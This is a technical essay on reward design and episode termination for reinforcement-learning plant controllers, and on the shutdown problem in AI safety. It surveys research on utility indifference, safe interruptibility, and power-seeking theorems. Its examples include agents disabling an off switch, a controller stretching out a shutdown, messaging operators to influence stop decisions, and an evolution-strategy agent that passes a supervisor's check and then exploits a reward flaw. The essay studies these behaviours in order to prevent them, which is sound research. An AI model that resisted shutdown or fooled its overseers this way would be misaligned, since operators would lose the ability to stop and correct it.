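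The penalty for a reset determines how strongly the controller avoids resets. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100, Humanoid's resets under SAC fell from 215 to 2, while its reward before deducting the penalty hardly changed. Ant, a four-legged robot, lost about an eighth of its reward under the same change. In a plant simulator, too small a penalty would produce a controller that trips the plant often, and its high average reward could hide this.

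An offset can disrupt training even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding 100 to every reward made all 20 combinations worse, and some robots did worse than robots moving at random. With γ = 0.99, the offset adds 10,000 to the value of every state, so small errors in the network's estimates can hide the differences in value between actions. Wan and colleagues solved this by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, a method called reward centering.

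Reward centering, which subtracts the average reward from each reward, is safe only if the simulation continues after a trip. If the episode ends at the trip, the subtraction acts as an offset that makes typical running worth about zero, the same as ending the episode. A controller that expects to do worse than average for a while therefore gains by tripping the plant.

Without any resets, some robots stayed stuck in poor positions, and others wandered ever further from the states they needed to learn about. Resets at random times, with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01 per step, improved most results. A plant simulator can use random resets without restoring the bias if their timing doesn't depend on the controller's actions and the program treats them as truncations.

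### Keeping every episode the same length

A simpler version leaves the plant stopped after a trip until the episode reaches its normal length, and the designer sets a reward s for each stopped step. Every policy then collects rewards for the same number of steps, so adding a constant to every step's reward, including s, changes every return by the same amount. The grid reward of Pan and colleagues subtracts the running cost from the cost of a blackout, and it ranks policies in the same way without simulating the stopped steps.

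The choice of s, the reward for each stopped step, matters most when the reward measures only error. If stopped steps receive 0 and running steps receive less than 0, the controller can still increase its total reward by tripping the plant. A designer can avoid this by continuing to calculate the error during the stop. A chemical plant that makes no product is far from its production target, so the stopped steps receive large penalties.

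The reward lost to a trip depends on how the program treats the time limit. Suppose the controller earns 1 for each step the plant runs and 0 for each step it is stopped, with γ = 0.99. If the time limit counts as a termination, a trip reduces the discounted return by about 100 early in a long run, 63 with 100 steps left, and less than 10 with ten steps left. A controller that knows the time could therefore take more risks towards the end.

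If the time limit counts as a truncation, a trip lowers the return by 100 whenever it happens, because the algorithm values a stopped plant as if it would never restart. That value is s/(1 − γ), the same form that algorithms in the imitation-learning studies learned for an absorbing state. The algorithm has plenty of data for learning it, since the simulator produces many stopped steps. For a plant that would restart within an hour, however, it makes the penalty for a trip too large.

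*PC-Gym* tests a related design on its simulated reactor, where crossing a limit brings a penalty but does not stop the plant or shorten the 60-step episode. The reactor temperature was supposed to stay between 321 K and 327 K. One controller received a penalty proportional to the size of any violation, and another received none. The measured probability of a violation was 0.0003 with the penalty and 0.0727 without it.

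The paper defines this measure as the share of episodes with a violation, but it appears to be the share of steps. Fifty test runs of 60 steps contain 3,000 steps, and the two figures match 1 and 218 violations out of 3,000. The penalty clearly worked under either definition. It also made the controller more cautious than necessary, since a reference controller with perfect knowledge of the reactor tracked its target better without any violations.

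Continuing the simulation past a limit suits limits that a plant can exceed and recover from. If the simulation continued past a trip limit, it would model a plant without a safety instrumented system. The controller might then learn to cross the limit briefly and come back, which it could not do in the real plant.

### Marking trips as truncations

Marking a trip as a truncation requires the smallest change to the code. The learning target at the trip becomes r + γV(s′) instead of r, so the controller no longer loses its future rewards when the episode ends.

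The controller no longer loses anything else at a trip either. If the network gives the tripped plant the same value as a running one, the value of hard running satisfies V = 1.5 + 0.99V, so V = 150. Gentle running is worth 100, so the controller runs the plant hard, as if trips had no consequences. A penalty P at the trip reduces the value of hard running to 150 − P. This is the same formula as for an immediate restart that subtracts K from the reward, so P must again exceed 50 to make gentle running the better choice.

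After a simulated restart, the program uses the estimated value of the plant's starting state, from which it has plenty of data, but after a truncation it uses the estimated value of the state just beyond the limit, where it has none. Suppose that P is 60, so that hard running should be worth 90. If the network overestimates the value beyond the limit by 30, it estimates hard running at about 120 and the controller chooses it. More training may not correct the error.

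Truncation is better suited to commanded shutdowns, as in the Lunar Lander experiment, because other episodes continue from similar states and supply the missing data. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* also gives a theoretical reason for truncating at a supervisor's stop. Its proofs assume that the task's dynamics stay the same, but marking the stop as a termination changes them, because a state that would have led to further flight is now treated as final. This argument doesn't apply to trips, because a real trip does change what the plant does next.

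### Paying the controller for the lost future

Another remedy still ends the episode at a trip but gives the controller the reward it would have received by continuing. This is called utility indifference, which *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) traces to work by Armstrong in 2010. It was designed for AI systems that people might need to shut down, but the calculation is the same for a plant.

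Let p be the probability of a stop, V_run the value of continuing, V_stop the value after a stop and B the added payoff. The expected return is

(1 − p)V_run + p(V_stop + B).

If an action raises p by a small amount, the return changes by that amount multiplied by V_stop + B − V_run. The controller is therefore indifferent to p when

B = V_run − V_stop.

When a trip ends the episode, V_stop is zero, so the payoff equals the continuation value. An offset changes both equally, so the controller's preference does not change.

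In training code, adding a payoff at the last step is almost the same as treating the trip as a truncation. If the payoff is γV(s′), the target is r + γV(s′) in both cases. A separate payoff gives the designer more choice. The designer can use the value of the last state inside the limit, where data exist, and subtract the real cost of a trip. Without that subtraction, the controller has no reason to avoid trips.

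Making an agent indifferent to shutdown requires an exact payoff. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a 2026 paper, restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or try to press it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't care about tampering in itself. In the paper's version, an agent that prefers some prospect it foresees without a press to one it foresees with a press will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button.

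An estimated payoff will almost never be exact, but a small error creates only a small incentive. Suppose the payoff is 5 too low and the controller can reduce the probability of a stop from 10% to 2%. Doing so raises its expected return by 0.08 · 5 = 0.4. In the theorem, tampering does not lower the return, so any gain is enough. A plant controller might have to move the process away from its targets to prevent the stop, and it would not gain if that lowered its expected return by more than 0.4. If the payoff is too high, the controller has a similar reason to cause the stop.

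A problem remains before the stop even if the system receives exactly as much for stopping as it would have expected to earn by continuing from that point. Carey shows this with small games in which an AI system receives this reward and always obeys a shutdown order in certain states, called button states. The system has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which can leave the human 50 worse off.

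In one version, avoiding the button state carries a small penalty. The system doesn't avoid that state, and a human can prevent the loss by ordering a shutdown at the right moment. In another version, avoiding the button state earns a small reward. The faulty system always avoids it, and no human instructions can make the average result positive. The payoff made the system indifferent to being stopped once it reached the button state, but not to whether it reached that state.

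A plant controller could face the same choice. Suppose that switching off the link that carries shutdown orders saves energy and so adds 0.01 to the reward at each step, for a discounted total of 1 at γ = 0.99. Under utility indifference, the controller's expected return is the same whether or not an order gets through, so it would switch off the link for the small saving. Designers can prevent this case by giving the controller no way to switch off the link.

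Carey considers setting the payoff so that the system is also indifferent before it reaches the button state. But an exactly indifferent system has no preferred action. If a human broke every tie, the human would make the decision whenever a shutdown was possible, which would defeat the purpose of an autonomous system.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews what indifference methods achieve. Earlier work established that these methods remove the incentive to control the shutdown instruction. They do not give the system a reason to make sure that it receives the right instruction, or to maintain equipment that it needs only during a shutdown. In a plant, such equipment might include a drain valve that stays closed in normal operation.

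A later variant, causal indifference, evaluates the system as if its actions could not affect the shutdown instruction. The system then has no reason to influence the instruction but has a reason to prepare for it. A simulator can approximate this by ordering shutdowns at random times and rewarding the controller for carrying them out well. According to Carey and Everitt, causal indifference still gives the system no reason to keep the human properly informed. A real operator's decision depends partly on the controller's reports, while random orders in a simulator do not.

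### Maximising the average reward

Discounting makes a controller undervalue what happens after a long outage. Average-reward training avoids this by maximising the reward per step over an unending run,

ρ = lim (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1))/T as T grows without limit.

An offset c shifts every policy's average by c, so it cannot change which policy is best. With an immediate restart, gentle running averages 1 and hard running averages 1.5 − 0.01K, so gentle running is again better when K exceeds 50.

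The method gives different results from discounting when the outage takes time. If a stopped plant earns 0 and a trip has no other cost, hard running earns 150 on average between trips, and an outage of L steps reduces its average per step to 150/(100 + L). Gentle running is better when the outage lasts more than 50 steps. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the outage would have to last 70 steps before gentle running became better.

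The gap can be much larger. Suppose hard running earns 2.1 a step and each trip stops the plant for a day. A controller with γ = 0.99 values hard running at about 106 and gentle running at 100, so it runs the plant hard, even though the plant would then operate only 4% of the time. Hard running averages 0.084 a step, compared with 1 for gentle running, so a controller trained on average reward runs the plant gently.

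Average-reward training cannot use ordinary terminations, because a controller that receives zero forever after an episode ends has an average reward of zero whatever it earned before (Hisaki and Ono, 2024). *RVI-SAC* therefore returns the robot to a starting state after a fall and subtracts a reset cost. This treats the reset as taking no time, so for a plant the designer would have to simulate the outage steps or include the lost production in the reset cost.

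The right reset cost is hard to find by trial. Earlier researchers used 100 for every robot, but when Hisaki and Ono tried costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on the Ant robot, 10 worked best. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) instead adjusts the cost gradually during training, and describes even the definition of an optimal cost as an open question. A plant designer has a better starting point, because an operator can estimate the lost production and the expense of a restart.

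Hisaki and Ono compared their method with SAC at several discount factors on six simulated robots, with ten training runs each. Their method did at least as well as SAC with the best discount factor on every robot except HalfCheetah. They scored policies by total reward over 1,000 steps, so the tests did not include the long outages where average reward should help most.

### Giving trips their own budget

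The remaining remedy takes safety out of the reward. The controller maximises its return, subject to a limit d on a separate cost:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over possible runs. The cost c might be 1 at a trip and 0 otherwise. The budget is measured in trips rather than reward, so the designer doesn't have to change it after rescaling the reward or adding an offset.

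A budget can also specify how many trips operators accept, which a fixed penalty cannot. Suppose the plant restarts immediately and operators accept an average of one trip per 500 steps. Running hard causes one trip per 100 steps, so the controller can run hard 20% of the time and gently the rest, for an average reward of 1.1. With a fixed penalty, it would run hard all the time if the penalty were below 50 and never if it were above that.

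Many algorithms find such a policy by raising a penalty during training while the controller exceeds the budget and lowering it when the controller stays well below. In this example the penalty should settle near 50, where gentle and hard running are equally good, but the policy may keep switching between them. Hisaki and Ono set their reset cost the same way. They specify how often resets may occur, and the algorithm finds the cost that achieves this.

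*PC-Gym* describes two ways to define the budget. The first caps the probability of violating each limit at each step. Even a cap of 0.1% per step allows up to a 6% chance that the controller violates that limit at least once in 60 steps. The second is a joint cap that covers the whole episode. The paper's experiment used an ordinary penalty rather than either constraint.

Milosevic and colleagues distinguish such budgets from methods that reduce future reward after a violation. A cumulative budget suits quantities that add up over time, such as fuel or total exposure. Milosevic and colleagues prove that fixing the probability of survival does not, in general, limit the accumulated cost. In a task with two states and two actions, that probability can stay the same while the cost grows without bound. A designer who needs to limit total exposure therefore has to count it directly.

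The formula above limits only the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed the budget. To keep each run within its budget, the controller must at least have access to the amount remaining, which the designer can add to its inputs.

Limiting how often trips may occur does not remove the original bias if the episode still ends at a trip. If each step of running gives a reward of −1 and the limit allows a trip in 5% of episodes, the controller increases its total reward by tripping in the full 5%, and each early trip avoids up to 100 in negative reward. The simulation therefore has to continue after a trip even with such a limit.

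### Comparing the remedies

The table assumes the designer applies each remedy alone and treats a commanded shutdown the same way as a trip. "Neutral" means the controller gains nothing by making the shutdown more or less likely.

| Remedy | Does an offset change the best policy? | Is a real trip still costly? | Is a commanded shutdown neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outage and restart | No, if it also applies to outage steps | Yes | No, it costs production |
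| Fixed-length episodes | No, if it also applies to stopped steps | Yes, if stopped steps earn less than running | No, it costs the rest of the episode |
| Truncation | No, if value estimates are accurate | No, unless the designer adds a penalty | Yes at the stop, if value estimates are accurate |
| Payoff equal to continuation value | No, the payoff changes with it | No, unless the designer subtracts a cost | Yes at the stop, but a small gain can still lead the controller to avoid it |
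| Average reward with resets | No, if outages count in full | Yes, if the reset cost is realistic | No, it costs production |
| Separate budget for trips | No, if the simulation continues after trips | Yes, once the budget is used up | No, it costs production and may use up the budget |

No single remedy penalizes trips while leaving the controller neutral about commanded shutdowns. A designer can get closer by simulating the outage after a trip and truncating the episode after a shutdown order. The controller then loses reward when it causes a trip, but loses no estimated reward when an operator stops a healthy plant. It could still gain by avoiding orders if doing so brought some other small benefit, as in Carey's games.

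The evidence for these answers varies. The effects of offsets follow from algebra and hold for any plant that meets the stated conditions. Thornley's theorem is also proved, while Carey's examples of failure are exact calculations in invented games.

Reset costs, reward centering and average-reward training were tested on simulated robots, and reward centering was also tested on video games. Truncation was tested in Lunar Lander. The only plant in these experiments is *PC-Gym*'s reactor. Its episodes never ended early, so the test measured the effect of a penalty but not of removing termination. None of these experiments combined simulated outages with truncated orders in a plant simulator, so the case for doing so rests only on argument.

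## Avoiding a trip and resisting a shutdown

If a simulator ends the episode at both trips and shutdown orders, a controller that earns positive rewards gains equally by avoiding either. Operators want the controller to keep the process inside its limits without preventing or delaying a stop that someone has ordered or that a hazard requires.

One way to tell trip avoidance from shutdown resistance is to check whether the controller removes the reason for the stop. If reactor pressure is rising and the controller adds cooling, it avoids a trip because the pressure falls and the plant no longer needs to stop. If it instead delays when operators learn about the pressure, it is resisting shutdown, since the plant keeps running and the hazard remains. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) makes a similar point about games. An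 agent that avoids ending a game does no harm, but the same incentive could lead a real-world system to resist people who try to shut it down.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* proposes that agents should shut down on request, not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. It drops Thornley's requirement that an agent should not cause its own shutdown, because a system about to do great harm perhaps should encourage people to stop it. A plant controller still needs some version of that requirement, since a controller with negative rewards gains by causing unnecessary shutdowns.

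### Three conditions for resistance

An incentive to keep running leads to shutdown resistance only under three further conditions:

- Stops of the relevant kind occurred in training, or the controller generalises to them from similar events.
- The controller's inputs allow it to predict such stops.
- The controller has an action that changes whether or when they come.

None of these requires the controller to have a concept of shutdown. It only has to learn that some states and actions tend to come before a loss of reward.

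A controller that only moves valve setpoints meets all three conditions for trips, because trips occur in training, the pressure reading gives warning, and the valves change the pressure. This is ordinary trip avoidance, as long as the pressure reading reflects the hazard.

If operators order a shutdown for a reason outside the process, such as maintenance, nothing in the process measurements predicts the order, and the controller can't prevent it by moving a valve. If they order a shutdown because the process is getting worse, the measurements do predict it, and the controller can make the order less likely by removing the fault or compensating for it. For example, a controller that opens a cooling valve further to make up for a dirty cooler keeps the temperature normal, so operators may notice the problem later. Any good controller compensates for faults to some extent, even without a reward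 for avoiding shutdown orders.

A valve controller that carries out a shutdown order can also affect how long the shutdown takes. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step until the plant has stopped and the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is about 18 for a 20-step shutdown and 63 for a 100-step one. The controller therefore gets a higher return by shutting the plant down more slowly, even if it cannot influence whether a shutdown is ordered.

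A controller that can also message operators or change alarm settings can affect what operators know, and so whether and when they order a stop. Training in a simulator can teach it to do this only if the simulator includes operators who respond to these actions. A controller that can already predict how people respond, as a language model might, could influence operators without this training.

| Kind of stop | Controller that only moves valve setpoints | Controller that can also message operators or change alarm settings |
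|---|---|---|
| Trip | Can predict and avoid it through the process | The same, if alarms are separate from the trip logic |
| Order because the process is getting worse | Can affect it through the readings that operators watch | Can also affect what operators learn and when |
| Order for an outside reason | Can at most affect how long the shutdown takes | May also affect the decision through messages |

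The table describes what each controller could influence. Whether it learns to do so depends on the training and on the reward, as before.

### When someone overrides the controller

An operator can also interrupt a controller without ending the episode, by taking over for a while and then returning control. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, show that this can still give the controller an incentive to avoid the operator.

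"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human has to shut it down and carry it in, which earns the robot nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors. The rewards are correct for the intended job, but the robot learns from the interruptions as if they were part of that job.

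A second example has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to the second for a reward of 1. Without interruptions, it can earn 1 at every step by moving back and forth, for a discounted total of 2. But suppose an operator forces it to take an action that earns nothing at least half of the time it is in the second state. Moving there is then worth less than 1.75, while staying in the first state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account never enters the second state.

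Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, not as an event in its environment. The agent should learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), from MIRI, an AI safety research institute, distinguishes interruptibility, which concerns changes to an agent's actions, from utility indifference, which concerns changes to its goals.

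Some algorithms meet this standard without any modification. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated return from taking action a in state s. The algorithm Q-learning uses the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually follows. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, the best next action is worth 90, and an operator who steps in half of the time forces an action worth 40. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.99 · 90, or about 90. Sarsa's average target is 1 + 0.99 · 65, or about 65. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid states where the operator steps in, while Q-learning learns the same values as without an operator. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change gives Sarsa the same property.

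The proof for Q-learning has demanding conditions. The environment must have finitely many states, every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions are allowed to become almost certain over time, but not so quickly that exploration stops. Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data can introduce a bias of its own.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the theory to any process that changes an agent's chosen action, including a supervisor, a safety constraint or a damaged motor. They compare four algorithms. Q-learning ignores the modifications, as does a version of Sarsa they call Virtual Sarsa, which computes its target from the action the policy would have chosen next. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out, so it accounts for future modifications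 but not the present one. An evolution strategy, which tries many policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, accounts for all of them.

In their main test, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but gets its choice only 90% of the time. Honest behavior earns 0 in the simulated task and 2 in the real one, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. The average rewards in the table follow from these numbers.

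The table also covers two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch before a supervisor uses it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random.

| Algorithm | Behavior in the supervision test | Average reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses the real task, tries to exploit the flaw and loses 3 | −2.6 | No | Yes |
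| Virtual Sarsa | The same | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulated task and exploits the flaw | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Exploits the flaw in the real task but behaves well in the simulation | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest agent would average 1.8, but the evolution strategy earned more by passing the supervisor's check and then exploiting the flaw. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because their attempts show the supervisor that something is wrong with the reward.

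The last two columns show the disadvantage of ignoring modifications: an agent that leaves its off switch alone for this reason also ignores damage to itself. A plant controller that doesn't account for an operator's override would also fail to account for a valve that no longer moves as commanded.

These agents are simple, and none needs to know in advance that an override is coming. In the causal diagram in *Discovering Agents* (2022), an agent sees the state before it decides but doesn't see whether a human modifies the decision. It can still learn which states usually lead to overrides.

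Langlois and Everitt did not test the algorithms engineers commonly use for plants, but their analysis suggests how two of them, DDPG and PPO, would respond to overrides. DDPG computes its target from the action its current policy would choose next, so it should ignore overrides if the program records the action that was carried out. If the program records the requested action instead, the override looks like part of the plant's behavior, and DDPG should take it into account. PPO learns from the rewards that actually followed, so it should take later overrides into account.

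### A safety system as an override

An override describes a real trip better than termination does. When the safety instrumented system acts, it takes control of certain valves, and the controller's commands to them have no effect. The plant then cools down, stands idle and restarts, and the controller eventually regains control of the valves. A plant that always restarts can also meet the condition that every state is reachable from every other, whereas a simulator that terminates at a trip meets it only if the algorithm also counts what happens after the reset.

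But a controller that ignored trips the way it ignored overrides would have no reason to avoid them. It would run the plant hard and trip it repeatedly, as it would if trips were marked as truncations without a penalty.

The proof's conditions also fit a safety system poorly. The agent has to keep exploring the states where interruptions happen, so interruptions must sometimes fail to occur during training, but a working safety system acts every time the plant reaches a limit. A simulator could let the plant continue past the limit on some runs, but its equations may no longer be valid there.

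Langlois and Everitt suggest that an algorithm can take one kind of stop into account and ignore another if the designer chooses which to treat as part of the environment. For a plant, the outage after a trip would be part of the environment, and an operator's override would be a modified action. The controller would then learn to avoid trips without learning to avoid overrides. Simulating outages but truncating episodes at shutdown orders separates the stops in the same way, but here the simulation continues during the override, so the algorithm can also learn what an orderly shutdown looks like.

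### Shutdown as a loss of options

A more general argument is that a capable system has a reason to stay on because doing so helps with almost any goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that self-preservation is likely to emerge for this reason. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) had already formalized part of the argument as theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

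Suppose a plant can settle permanently into one of three conditions: stopped, low load or high load. A controller that maximises its average reward over an unending run moves to the condition with the highest reward and stays there. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these conditions, and stopping has the highest reward in two of them. With nine running conditions and one stopped, stopping is best in only a tenth of the possible orders.

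Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with chance events and repeating cycles. They start with any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the agent can settle into several other conditions, most of the resulting reward functions make it best to avoid a given terminal state. In their Pac-Man example, avoiding immediate death is best under most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's score.

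The terminal state in this theorem can have any reward, positive or negative, and the agent receives it at every later step. The result therefore doesn't depend on the zero that a learning algorithm assigns to the end of an episode. Adding a constant to every state's reward, including the terminal state's, doesn't change which policies are optimal.

The theorem does depend on a stop being permanent. Turner and colleagues measure the "power" of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

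POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the highest return the agent can achieve from s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over reward functions. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to another state has a power of 2/3.

If two states can each reach the other in one step, however, their power differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99. A longer outage can make the difference larger. But for an agent that maximises its average reward, a trip that always leads back to normal operation removes no options. The argument therefore applies much less strongly to a trip than to permanent decommissioning or replacement of the controller.

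A restart may matter to an agent only if the agent's model of the world includes it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) distinguishes the terminal states of ordinary training, which an outside reset undoes, from states with no continuation in the agent's own model. By that standard, a stop can be final for a controller whose model leaves out the restart, even if operators later restart the plant.

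Turner and colleagues write that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, if that were physically possible. They caution that their theorems cover only optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have, and only environments with finitely many states that the agent observes fully. They add that designers try to choose good rewards, so the reward a system receives is not a random permutation.

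### What a trained agent does in a new situation

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address the last of these caveats. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, represented as a reward function. Training data can't fully determine that goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to reach either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

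Krakovna and Kramar define the "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals that would have produced the right behavior in training. They assume the agent learns one of these goals at random. The agent then faces a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can shut down or do something else.

The proof swaps rewards between the shutdown state and a running state that the agent can revisit. Suppose one goal compatible with training gives 50 once for shutting down and at most 0.4 per step for running. With γ = 0.99, running is worth at most 40, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the 50 with the reward of a running state in which the agent can remain, staying there is worth 5,000 and shutting down is worth at most 0.4, so the agent keeps running. The swap changes only rewards for states outside the training data, so the new goal is also compatible with training.

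Each suitable running state produces a different goal of this kind. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

Unlike the theorem of Turner and colleagues, this one relies on the shutdown state giving its reward only once. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, and its conclusion can fail if they are. If every step of running gives a reward of −1 and shutting down gives −2 once, the agent shuts down. After a swap, shutting down gives −1 once and running in the chosen state gives −2 per step, so the agent still shuts down.

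The theorem also assumes that no state from the training data can be reached from the new situation, but a plant in an unfamiliar upset can often return to normal operation, which is common in the controller's training data. What the controller learned from normal operation would then limit which goals could lead it to avoid shutdown.

Gunter and colleagues study the opposite case, where the new setting closely resembles the old one. Suppose that every policy with a nearly optimal return reaches a safe stop in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, policies that meet a stricter standard of near-optimality will reach a safe stop in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. The exception is "playing dead", in which the agent enters a state that looks almost like a safe stop but that it can leave again. For a plant, a hot standby mode might be such a state. Good shutdown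 behavior in a simulator may therefore not carry over to a plant with such a mode, even if the two are otherwise very similar.

### Two critiques from 2026

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument. His main concern is whether it shows that AI could permanently disempower humanity, and he argues that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which falls well short of that. This objection doesn't matter for a plant controller, because avoiding shutdown is itself the problem there.

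Thorstad's second objection does matter here. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions now favor entering Dreamland. If agents really would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states alike, counting states doesn't predict what it will do.

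The same thing can happen when an engineer models a plant in more detail. With one stopped state and two running states, stopping is best in a third of the reward orders. If the engineer splits the stopped state of the same plant into four, such as cooling, idle, under repair and ready to restart, and the plant can remain in any of them permanently, stopping is best in two thirds of the orders.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. His example is a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes would make robbery attractive, but this doesn't mean the person could easily have become a robber. Adding more crimes to the person's options doesn't make a crime much more likely either.

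This objection is strong for controllers with a known reward. A designer can calculate whether that reward favors stopping, so the share of other rewards that would favor it is irrelevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. The counting argument is more useful when nobody knows what goal a system has learned, which is the case Krakovna and Kramar consider.

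*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every training-compatible goal is equally likely. Modern AI systems learn general features of situations, such as theft, and apply them to new cases. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is therefore unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. Similarly, a system might learn to honor shutdown requests in general. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random choice of goal among the assumptions that future work should examine.

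This reply relies on evidence from large models trained on a lot of data. A small network that converts 41 measurements into valve positions has probably not learned a general concept of a request. Its behavior in an unfamiliar state may be hard to predict, but that alone doesn't make it likely to avoid shutdown. It may not have a goal in the theorem's sense.

The paper also argues that an agent that receives a shutdown request should raise its estimate of the chance that continuing will cause harm, and may then prefer to stop. Thornley's theorem, discussed with the payoffs for lost future reward, describes an agent's preferences before any request. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could answer by showing that agents would misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, but says they still have to make that case. A plant controller can use a shutdown order as evidence of harm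 only if the order is among its inputs and training has shown it what orders mean.

Thorstad's final concern is the drawbacks of solutions. He discusses work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button to extend a run from two steps to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while the trained agent presses it half the time. A plant controller trained this way would have no reason to prefer a long run to one that ends early in a trip, so removing its resistance to shutdown would also remove its avoidance of trips.

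### Staying on as an end in itself

In the arguments so far, staying on is a means of collecting reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how staying on could become a goal in its own right, even for a system whose task is to shut down. The steps such a system takes towards shutdown are valuable because they lead to it. If the system confuses this value with reward, it treats each step as rewarding and can collect more by never shutting down.

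Suppose a controller receives 10 for completing an orderly shutdown. With γ = 0.99, the state one step before completion is worth 9.9. If the controller treats that 9.9 as a reward for each step it spends there, waiting forever is worth 990, while finishing is worth only 10. A designer could create a milder version of this problem by rewarding progress towards shutdown without penalising the controller for going backwards. The imitation learner that stepped back from its goal to collect the same reward twice had a similar incentive.

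*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines the difference formally. One type of agent maximises the discounted number of steps for which it is alive:

E[1(alive₀) + γ · 1(alive₁) + γ² · 1(alive₂) + …],

where 1(alive) is 1 if the agent is running and 0 otherwise. The other type maximises ordinary reward and stays on only because that brings more of it. The paper argues that behavior alone may not reveal which type an agent is.

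For a controller that receives a constant reward of 1 per running step and 0 afterwards, the two formulas are identical. The constant-reward controllers in the grid survey were therefore trained only to survive. That made them fairly good at preventing blackouts, but it doesn't mean they had any desire to survive.

The table compares what the main arguments require.

| Argument | Must the stop end the rewards? | Other main requirements |
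|---|---|---|
| Survival bias in training | Yes | Positive continuation value |
| Orseau and Armstrong on interruptions | No | An override that lowers reward, and an algorithm that takes overrides into account |
| Turner and colleagues | No, but the stop must be permanent | An optimal policy and several other conditions to settle into |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Yes, shutdown pays only once | No negative rewards, a high discount factor, an unfamiliar situation and a randomly chosen goal |
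| *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* | Yes, finishing ends the mistaken rewards | Confusion of value with reward |

Changing how a simulator ends its episodes can therefore remove survival bias, but not the incentive to avoid overrides.

### Does a narrow controller have a shutdown problem?

One can reasonably argue that none of this applies to an ordinary plant controller, which converts measurements into valve positions. It has no knowledge of operators or of itself, and its network usually stays fixed after training. The safety instrumented system works independently of it. On this view, avoiding trips is simply good control, and shutdown resistance is a problem for far more capable systems.

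*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives this view some support. It concludes that behavior resembling self-preservation can appear as a side effect when a system pursues goals competently and has enough situational awareness and access to tools. It finds no evidence of a survival drive like an animal's. A valve controller lacks this situational awareness and access to tools.

In many plants, a controller that learns to avoid trips does not also learn to resist shutdown orders. If the orders are given for reasons unrelated to the process and carried out by separate equipment, a valve controller cannot predict or change them. If no orders occurred in training, the controller could not have learned to avoid them there, and a small network is unlikely to generalise from trips to orders it cannot detect.

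But resisting a shutdown doesn't require awareness. The Lunar Lander policy learned to avoid a supervisor's stops using only its engines, even though this interfered with landing. Some of Langlois and Everitt's agents, which store their estimates in a simple table, learned to disable an off switch. These agents had learned only which states and actions led to more reward.

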